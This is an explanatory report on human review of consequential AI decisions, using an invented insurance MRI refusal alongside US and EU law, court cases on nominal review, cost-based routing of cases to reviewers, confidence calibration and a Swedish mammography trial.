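# Human review of consequential AI decisions, and when automated evidence can be trusted

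## What human review of an AI decision involves

In human review of an AI decision, a person called the reviewer examines an AI system's output and approves, changes or rejects it. Changing or rejecting the output is called an override. Organisations use human review mainly for consequential decisions, which are those that materially affect someone's health, money, job, rights or access to a service. For example, a health insurer may ask a doctor to confirm that it should refuse a treatment, or an employer may ask a recruiter to confirm a shortlist.

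Lawyers in Europe mostly call human review "human oversight", while engineers tend to say "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the engineers' phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. Someone who uses the phrase today may mean any of these roles.

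### A refused scan, from request to audit

Health insurers in the United States often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before a planned test or treatment. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy research organisation KFF, describes the procedure as a way to reduce low-value care and restrain costs. A briefing from EviCore (2024), a company that reviews scan requests for insurers, sets out the usual steps. Software checks the request, a nurse and then a doctor may review it, and the reviewing doctor may talk to the doctor who made the request. The process ends with an approval letter or a denial letter that gives clinical reasons and appeal rights.

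Suppose that a patient, Ruth Adler, has had back pain for two months and that it now runs down one leg. Her doctor asks her insurer to cover an MRI scan. The insurer covers such scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy have failed. Its AI system reads the request and the attached notes, finds no physiotherapy, and recommends refusal. The physiotherapist's letter is in fact on page 31 of a faxed attachment that the software could not read. (The patient, the insurer and the policy are invented.)

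The system's output is a recommendation, and at this point nothing has happened to Adler. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates four stages that are easily confused: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Here the system predicts that the request fails the insurer's criteria and recommends refusal, a doctor decides, and the insurer's mail software executes the decision by sending a letter. Faults can occur at any stage. The prediction can be inaccurate, the recommendation can rest on a ground the insurer is not allowed to use, the doctor can accept it without thinking, and the software can send something nobody authorised.

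The reviewer is Dr Menon, a physician who works for the insurer. The design of his screen largely determines what he can find. Suppose it shows the recommendation, a short summary ("no conservative treatment documented"), the policy clause and a link to the forty-page file. If Menon reads only the summary, he cannot catch the mistake, because the same software wrote the summary and missed the same letter. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that effective oversight needs a capacity for assessment that is at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. A clearer summary or a confidence score (the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right) would help Menon work faster, but would not show him the letter on page 31.

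Menon's screen lets him approve the refusal, override it and cover the scan, or ask Adler's doctor for more documents, but whether he can really use these options depends on his employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists some of the conditions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026): the operator's task description explicitly includes the power to override, the operator has a maximum workload for each shift, and anyone who halts the whole system over a suspected fault is safe from reprisal. A reviewer can also override an output that was right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the most demanding form of oversight should reduce harm introduced by human intervention as well as harm from the system.

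In this case Menon approves, and the insurer sends the letter. Its software stores the output, Menon's user name, the time and the button he pressed. This entry is an example of automated evidence: logs, test results, system snapshots, scores or summaries that software produces and people use to show that something happened or works. An audit trail is a series of entries in time order, kept so that others can check who or what took each action.

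Eight months later, an auditor draws Adler's case in a sample. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling at a fixed rate, such as 10% of the logs, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The auditor wants to know whether a control worked. A control is a step an organisation takes to prevent or detect a particular failure, in this case a doctor's sign-off on every refusal. The auditor did not observe Menon and has to rely on the records the insurer kept.

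A close real counterpart is WISeR, a pilot in which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the public insurance programme mainly for older people, has private companies use AI to help review requests for certain Medicare services. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031. The American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) reports CMS's assurance that licensed clinicians will make the final decisions, and includes the College's warning of unintended consequences. A question-and-answer sheet that Warren County, New Jersey, hosts online adds that technology alone cannot refuse a request, and that CMS will audit the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage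 criteria and cut payments for inaccurate ones.

That audit tests whether the answer was right. An auditor could find that Adler was wrongly refused without learning whether Menon had opened Adler's file, and a doctor can make a correct refusal without ever looking at the file.

The human step in WISeR applies to refusals. Evernorth, which owns EviCore, has a similar policy. Its *Transforming medical necessity review* states that the company's AI only speeds up approvals and that a person takes part in any other decision. If the software had found the physiotherapy letter, Adler might have had her scan without any doctor at the insurer reading her request.

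### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe where the person stands:

- **Human in the loop:** the decision takes effect only after a person approves it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- **Human over the loop:** a person sets the goals and limits beforehand and checks overall results, without looking at each case.

Baum and Laux offer a good test for telling an approval requirement from a chance to veto, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. If Menon is at lunch, a gate holds Adler's letter back, but a switch lets it go out once the time to veto runs out. An older scale of automation treats the switch as only slightly more automated than the gate, placing them at level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts) and level 5 (the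 computer acts if the human approves).

| Arrangement | In the scan case | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Menon must sign each refusal | The refusal waits | Approval turns into routine when volume is high |
| On the loop | Refusals go out at five o'clock; a doctor watches the queue and can stop one | The refusal goes out | Attention fades and alerts pile up |
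| Over the loop | A medical director sets the rules and reads monthly totals | The refusal goes out | Harm to one patient comes to light late |

The last column follows Darapaneni and colleagues, who recommend combining the arrangements according to the stakes. Delay alone does not change the category. A doctor who reviews last night's refusals in the morning, before any letters go out, can still change them, while one who reads the same list a week after the letters go out can only improve future decisions.

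Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In the definitions that an EU expert group adopted in 2019, given in the web guide *Human Agency and Oversight*, "in the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. The group also used "human in command" for someone who oversees the system's overall activity and decides when to use it, which is close to "over the loop". But Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate "human in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. If the predictions have no effect until the researcher approves them, the review is a gate, which Baum and Laux would call "in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that indiscriminate talk of loops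 obscures what the person does and what the review achieves, while making the system look as good as possible. The term an organisation uses is therefore weak evidence of how it reviews decisions in practice.

Researchers also disagree about whether Menon oversees anything. Baum and Laux consider him a working part of the decision, and somebody who must click "approve" for every case without judging it is not thereby an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view, that a gate people pass as routine provides no oversight. Gaube and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Baum and Laux, similarly distinguish a task from its oversight. If an AI tool flags possible bleeding on head scans, the radiologist who reads the flagged scans is performing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it. But they also count a radiologist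 who corrects an AI-written report on one patient as real-time oversight, so the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to fill both roles, but then they want somebody independent of the front line to examine the pattern of decisions. For the insurer, that would mean a second doctor who regularly re-reads a share of Menon's signed cases.

Organisations may soon stop requiring human approval of AI decisions. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

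### Approval and appeal

The insurer starts the approval before a decision takes effect, and it covers every refusal. An appeal comes afterwards and covers only the refusals that people contest, because Adler or her doctor has to start it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm then.

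Some steps fall between an initial refusal and a formal appeal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) explains that under WISeR, a provider may resubmit a refused request any number of times and may ask to discuss it with a clinician. A formal Medicare appeal is available only if the provider then submits a claim for payment and the claim is denied.

Few people appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that patients or providers appealed 11.5% of refusals by the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, or about nine of every 100 refusals overall.

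The reversal rate is not the first reviewers' error rate, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not, and KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document. Reversal rates also depend on the appeal rules. In KFF's 2025 data from the largest insurers, Medicare Advantage plans reversed 67% of appealed standard refusals, against 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may push the plan to look harder the first time. None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not.

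Adler's doctor appeals and sends the physiotherapist's letter as a separate document, and the insurer agrees to pay. The appeal corrects the decision after Adler has spent several weeks in pain, but it reveals nothing about how Menon reached it.

### Software agents that ask permission

The same arrangement arises when companies use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent tidying a live customer database might ask an engineer for approval before deleting 4,000 records it has classed as duplicates. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments. It advises companies to keep the request short, make the risk clear, and refuse the action by default if the supervisor cannot be reached.

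The material on the screen causes the same problem as Menon's summary. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, shows a plain-language explanation beside a complicated command, for instance that it will back up a database without modifying the original. An engineer who cannot read the command has only the agent's account of what it will do. The engineer is usually also the person who wants the job finished, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that approval prompts of this kind blur the line between user and overseer. An appeal is little help once the records are gone, because recovery then depends on whether anyone kept a copy.

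A company can also set limits on an AI agent in advance. At Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, the human resources director specifies before each monthly payroll run which employee records an agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and a log records both blocked attempts and completed steps. Setting limits this way is closer to over-the-loop oversight.

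### Whether the person judged, and whether anyone can tell

Menon's approval raises the questions of whether he really judged Adler's case and whether he became responsible for the decision by signing it. EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions rather than being a formality, and cites the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. Someone who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias, contributes little beyond a signature. Signing does not transfer responsibility either. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the organisation remains accountable for what it delegated, and that a reviewer without the information or authority to prevent a failure is there mainly to absorb the blame.

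The other question is whether the evidence of Menon's judgement can be believed. The stored entry shows at most that someone logged in as Menon pressed a button at a certain time. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or a very short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But an experienced doctor working with a system that is usually right could also override it rarely or respond quickly.

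The evidence a review leaves can be completely unrelated to the quality of the judgement. Suppose one doctor reads all forty pages of a file, thinks about them and clicks "approve", leaving only a user name and a time. A colleague opens the next file for six seconds and clicks the same button, but the software adds a ready-made paragraph stating that the physician has reviewed the full clinical record. An auditor who has only the two entries would probably prefer the colleague's.

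## Why organisations keep a person in the decision

How well Dr Menon did his job depends on what the job was. Lawmakers, companies and researchers give four main reasons for having a person approve a consequential decision: the person can catch errors, supply facts the system lacks, answer for the outcome, and give the people affected someone to contest it with. These purposes make different demands on the reviewer, so someone who serves one well may be useless for another.

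### What each reason demands of the reviewer

People usually give errors as the first reason for keeping a person in the decision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of a bill on AI in health insurance, quotes the campaign group Oakland Privacy on the errors it expected from insurers' software, including inaccurate data entry and wrongly weighted factors. To catch such errors, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the system, time to read it, and enough skill to recognise a wrong answer.

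The reviewer also has to be better than the system on at least some cases. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, including in decision tasks. The combination gained when the AI was not the stronger of the two. As systems improve, the case for using a person to catch errors may therefore weaken, but organisations will still need someone who is answerable for the decision.

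A human reviewer can also supply facts that a model lacks. The committee's analysis recounts how a hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new patients were at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients, which could have killed them. Asthmatics in the records had died less often than other patients, but only because doctors automatically gave them extra care. The model fitted the records well but lacked this fact, which a doctor on the ward could have supplied.

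To fill a gap like that, the reviewer needs a source outside the file, such as clinical experience, research too recent for the software's criteria, or a phone call to the patient's doctor. Ruth Adler's physiotherapy letter was in her file, so a careful reader could have found it. If her doctor had forgotten to attach it, Menon could have learned of the physiotherapy only by asking.

A person who answers for a decision needs the authority to say no, and must know the grounds well enough to explain them to a patient, a regulator or a court. This does not strictly require reading every case. A medical director can answer for a thousand refusals she never saw, as a minister answers for a department, provided she controls how her staff do the work. A junior reviewer's name on a letter provides much less accountability if the reviewer cannot change anything.

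Someone who contests a decision needs to be able to reach a person who will listen to new information and can change the result. That person need not be the first reviewer, who may want to defend the original answer, and they can talk after the decision has been made. A good appeals desk would be enough if people used it, but most refusals go unchallenged.

### American insurance law

Section 1367.01 of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a competent, licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, which became law in September 2024, applied the rule to software. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide after reviewing and considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and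 individual circumstances. If Menon worked under this law and read only the four-word summary on his screen, his review would arguably not have met its requirements, even if the refusal had been correct.

Other provisions of the same section serve the remaining purposes. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and let the state inspect it. A refusal letter must give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, and the patient must be told how to file a grievance. The Act is less clear about approvals. It forbids software to deny, delay or modify care, which suggests that software may approve it, but the next sentence allows only a clinician to determine medical necessity.

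The bill's author wanted the final say to rest with professionals who "understand the complexities of each patient's situation", and the committee's analysis cited a class action against UnitedHealth over algorithmic refusals. Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature removed the clause on a clinician's final approval. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that by 2025 many insurers had voluntarily pledged something similar, that medical professionals would review refusals involving clinical issues.

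Other states have since passed laws of their own. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four:

| State | What the law requires when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A licensed clinician reviews the doctor's recommendation, the clinical history and the individual circumstances | 11 June 2026 |
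| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision; AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for refusal | 1 July 2026 |
| Georgia | A clinical peer takes part before AI may issue a refusal, and AI may not supersede the peer's judgement | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | The person deciding exercises independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on recommendations from any other source | 1 January 2027 |

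(A clinical peer is, roughly, a clinician in the same field as the requesting doctor.)

A ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a decision is easy to satisfy, since a glance from a doctor arguably means the software didn't decide alone. Utah's requirement of "independent medical judgement" is much more demanding, but an inspector cannot see whether the reviewer exercised it. Washington and California specify what the clinician must look at, which is at least possible to check. Washington also makes insurers report each year the percentage of their refusals that were made with help from AI. Illinois has extended human review beyond questions of medical necessity. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* explains that from 2028 a person there must review every "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim under a cheaper billing code than the one the doctor submitted.

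These laws may not protect Adler if her employer is self-insured. Many US employers are, which means they pay their workers' medical claims themselves, often hiring an insurer only to administer them. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also override state rules on AI in claims review. Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025) puts about two-thirds of covered workers in self-insured plans today, although only about 6% of plans were self-insured when Congress passed the Act. Menon could therefore have a state-law duty in only one of two identical requests, depending on how each patient's plan is funded.

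ERISA has its own standard, a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the US Department of Labor has not yet explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The department's case against a large claims administrator may indicate its view. It accused the administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without judging medical necessity in each one, and the administrator settled by setting up a compensation fund. KFF notes that the process did not necessarily involve AI.

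Federal rules for public insurance are somewhat firmer. Medicare Advantage plans must have a health professional review refusals based on medical necessity, and may not rely on an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances. In Medicaid, which mainly serves people on low incomes, managed-care plans must have "an individual" with suitable expertise make any refusal, though the rule does not mention AI.

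The state laws may not last. The Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protection alone, and it is unclear whether rules about insurance reviewers would be overridden. Under a December 2025 executive order, the administration has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders cannot override state laws by themselves.

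### Rules in Europe and Asia

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can involve a human reviewer before making such a decision. It may fully automate the decision only if a contract with the person affected requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

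Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For most systems, it does not require a person to approve each decision, so a well-designed human-on-the-loop arrangement could comply. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

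Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force and postponed most of the high-risk obligations, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. National Law Review notes that these systems include AI for employment, education and credit assessment. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European trade association for the leasing industry. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide rule on human review of automated decisions.

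China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right much like the one in Article 22. They may refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their interests. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to provide for human supervision. Singapore's framework for AI agents, which includes approval checkpoints, is voluntary.

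### Telling real involvement from nominal

When a rule applies only to decisions made without a person, companies have an incentive to add someone who just clicks to approve. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to say a system had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to decide how much involvement is enough.

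California's privacy regulations answer with a definition. California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) put them into effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply with that part. They must then notify people and offer them certain rights when technology replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making in a significant decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* sets out the exception. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules if the reviewer:

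1. knows how to interpret the technology's output;
2. reviews and analyses that output and weighs it with other information; and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier, much broader draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency would have covered any tool whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. The final rules do not cover a recruiter who relies heavily on a score but also reads the CV and is free to disagree.

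The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the same problem on 4 April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. It said its internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud.

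The court did not accept this for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków risk team had spoken to before deciding. Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the judgment as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. (One of its members advised the drivers' lawyer.) The court therefore treated the three decisions as solely automated, reversing the lower court on this point. The fourth driver had attended a personal interview before Uber closed the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible.

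California's regulations describe a suitable reviewer, while the Amsterdam judges looked for evidence that a review had taken place. Uber's procedure might well have met the California definition as written, since it gave fraud staff the job of weighing other facts and the power to clear a driver. That definition does not require anyone to hear the affected person, whereas the Amsterdam rulings differed between drivers depending on whether they had been heard. The court's approach also has a weakness, because a company could hold interviews that never change the result.

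In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Companies therefore cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having one firm compute the answer and an employee of another adopt it.

Real human involvement can also reduce what the affected person is able to learn about the algorithm. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber judgment and two related ones, criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the GDPR's right to an explanation of an algorithm to solely automated decisions. The driver who had been interviewed lost his claim to that information. In 2020 the Austrian regulator had granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

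In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for other account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) calls this the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. This time the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026). The decisions included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

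### The objection that review shifts the blame

All these rules assume that adding a person makes decisions better. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, the policy scholar Ben Green called that an "uninterrogated assumption", and Wilson and colleagues build on his criticism. Green cites evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. He argues that a rule requiring oversight still reassures lawmakers and the public, so an agency can adopt a system that would look unacceptable on its own. When the system does harm, the agency can blame whoever approved the output. Green concludes that human oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the results.

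Adler's case fits this description closely. A regulator that knew the insurer's software could not read faxed attachments would be unlikely to let it refuse scans on its own. The fault seems tolerable when a doctor signs every refusal, and if Adler complains, the blame falls on Menon, who signed hers. Yet Menon did not choose the software, write the summary or decide how many cases he had to review in an hour.

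Doctors who use AI to treat patients are in a similar position. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that the health system relies on "the individual provider in the room" to do much of the work of ensuring that AI is safe and effective, and that a growing body of research shows that doctors are poorly prepared to do it. Price thinks the idea that physicians hold final responsibility no longer matches how modern medicine works.

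Critics have proposed moving the burden elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues want people to ask what effect the human has in any deployed system and what evidence there is for it. They regard a reviewer with no evident effect as a sign of humanwashing. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public approves its adoption. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva to regulate insurers' algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates high-risk medical devices. Specialised state offices would validate each algorithm before an insurer could use it and monitor it afterwards. Because the duties would fall on the software vendor, the law would regulate a product rather than an employer's health plan, and so might fall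 outside ERISA. Oliva concedes that courts may disagree, in which case the law would not cover self-insured plans.

These proposals would probably do more to correct systematic faults than any number of tired reviewers could. A state laboratory that tested the insurer's software on faxed files would find that it misses letters, and could keep it off the market until the vendor fixed it. But the laboratory cannot know what is on page 31 of Adler's file, or that her doctor forgot to attach something. A good average result also may not hold at an insurer that receives most requests by fax. Price also accepts that regulators and accreditation laboratories can do only some of the work centrally, that hospitals must do some of it in their own setting, and that some remains with the clinician, who presumably knows the patient.

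Somebody therefore has to look at individual cases, at least where the facts vary as much as they do in medicine. But that alone is no reason to blame the reviewer for the software's mistakes. California's statute partly separates reviewing cases from taking the blame. A clinician decides each refusal, but a medical director must ensure that the whole process complies with the law, the insurer must keep checking the tool's accuracy, and the state can penalise the insurer for failures. Even so, the letter to Adler's doctor would give Menon's name and telephone number.

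## Choosing which decisions wait for a person

A large insurer receives far more requests than its doctors can read, so it needs a rule for which ones go to Dr Menon and which are processed without review. Engineers call this step routing. It matters as much as the review itself, because even a careful reviewer cannot correct an output he never sees.

### What goes in and what comes out

A routing rule can use a case's stakes, reversibility, novelty and legal category, along with the system's confidence score. The stakes are the harm a wrong decision would do, and reversibility is how much of that harm somebody could undo later. Ruth Adler can still get her scan on appeal, but she has already spent weeks in pain. Novelty is how far the case differs from those the developers used to train and test the system. For example, a forty-page fax is novel for software tested on typed forms. The legal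 category can be enough to decide the routing. Where the law requires a clinician for every medical refusal, a high confidence score makes no difference.

The rule then assigns the case to one of four routes. The system may act automatically, act automatically with a person checking a random sample of its decisions afterwards, wait for one reviewer's approval, or wait for approval from two. Sampling usually comes too late to help the person affected, but without it an organisation has little idea how often its automatic decisions are wrong.

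### When a review is worth its cost

The simplest way to choose is to compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *H* the harm if it stands, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) and *R* the cost of a review. On average a review prevents harm of *p* × *c* × *H*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* ÷ (*c* × *H*).

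Suppose Menon's review costs $20, a wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm, and he catches 60% of wrong refusals. Then *c* × *H* is $3,000, and $20 ÷ $3,000 is about 0.67%, or 1 in 150. The insurer should send him every refusal with a higher chance than that of being wrong.

The threshold depends heavily on the harm. If a wrong decision did only $100 of damage, the threshold would be 33%, and hardly any case would be worth reviewing. The threshold also depends on the catch rate. If Menon caught only 20% of errors, it would rise to 2%, and under the formula he would be sent fewer cases. This can mislead, because it might be better to give him more time or the original documents.

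The same reasoning applies to a second reviewer. Menon misses 40% of the errors, so a colleague who catches 60% of those prevents harm of *p* × 0.4 × 0.6 × $5,000, which exceeds $20 when *p* is above 1.67%. On these figures, one reviewer is enough when *p* is between 0.67% and 1.67%, and a second is worthwhile above that. This assumes that the colleague doesn't tend to miss the same errors as Menon, but two doctors who read the same four-word summary would both miss Adler's letter.

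The formula leaves out false overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct output. Suppose Menon does this to 1% of correct outputs, and each mistake also does $5,000 of harm. That adds about $50 to the cost of each review, more than his time costs, and raises the threshold to about 2.3%. If a false override costs only $500, perhaps because the insurer pays for an unnecessary scan, the threshold is about 0.83%.

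It also leaves out delay, which affects people whose cases the system got right. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours for spinal injections. On one trip this year he learned that he now needed approval first. He had to come back about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving.

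*H* also depends on whose losses are counted. The insurer pays the $20 while Adler bears most of the harm, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller *H* and review far fewer decisions. Some harms, such as severe pain, a death, or a refusal with nobody willing to listen, have no convincing price. An organisation can assign them a large number, but that number is a moral judgement, and it may be more honest to require review for such decisions.

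The formula undervalues review because it treats each case separately. A single fault, such as unreadable faxes, can cause thousands of wrong refusals, and a reviewer who notices it in one file may prevent the rest. This is a good reason to keep sampling cases below the threshold.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

Nobody knows *p* for an individual case, so organisations often use the system's confidence score instead. With a threshold of 0.67%, the system would act alone whenever its score was above 99.33%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 99.5% of the outputs with a score of 99.5% are correct.

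Suppose 10,000 refusals have that score. If the score is accurate, 50 are wrong, and reviewing all 10,000 would cost $200,000 to prevent $150,000 of harm. The insurer can reasonably skip those reviews. If the system is overconfident and is right only 97% of the time, 300 are wrong, and the same $200,000 would prevent $900,000 of harm. But no reviewer sees these cases, because they are all above the cut-off.

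Scores that are right on average can still be wrong for one group of requests. Suppose that 9,500 of the requests arrived as typed forms, with 10 errors, and 500 arrived by fax, with 40 errors. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, but the rate for faxed requests is 8%, twelve times the threshold. Adler's refusal might well have a high score, since the software found nothing in her file to contradict it. A sensible rule would send any file with unreadable pages to a person, whatever the score.

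*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, warns that a fabricated answer can look identical to a sound one until someone compares it with the source material. It adds that a provider can quietly update a model, changing its behaviour without any change by the customer. Scores calibrated before such an update may therefore be unreliable after it.

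Asking the system to pick out the hard cases has the same weakness. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes most reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials by itself. It passes a report to a person if it cannot interpret the report, or if there is doubt about how serious the event was or what caused it. The person would therefore not see a serious event that the software had confidently classed as minor.

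The remedy is to check a fairly large random sample of the automatic decisions against the original documents. If such a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). A hundred cases without errors show only that the rate is probably below 3%. An insurer would need about 450 to show that it is probably below 0.67%, and another 450 faxed cases for the same assurance about faxes. These limits hold only if the checkers catch every error in the sample.

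### Breast screening in Sweden

In traditional Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the ones that need only one reader. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The score estimates how likely a cancer is, not how confident the system is in its own answer.

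*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

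| | AI-supported screening | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut is too strong because the data are also compatible with no difference. The evidence for the gain in detection is stronger. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers without more false positives.

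This is strong evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well. It does not support removing the radiologist from low-risk cases, since every mammogram still had at least one reader. According to Lund University's account of the trial, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so some of the extra cancers they found may be due to the marks rather than the routing.

The researchers could also count missed cancers, which usually become apparent in time. But if an insurer wrongly refuses a scan and the patient gives up, the mistake may never come to light.

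### Refusals in Medicare's WISeR pilot

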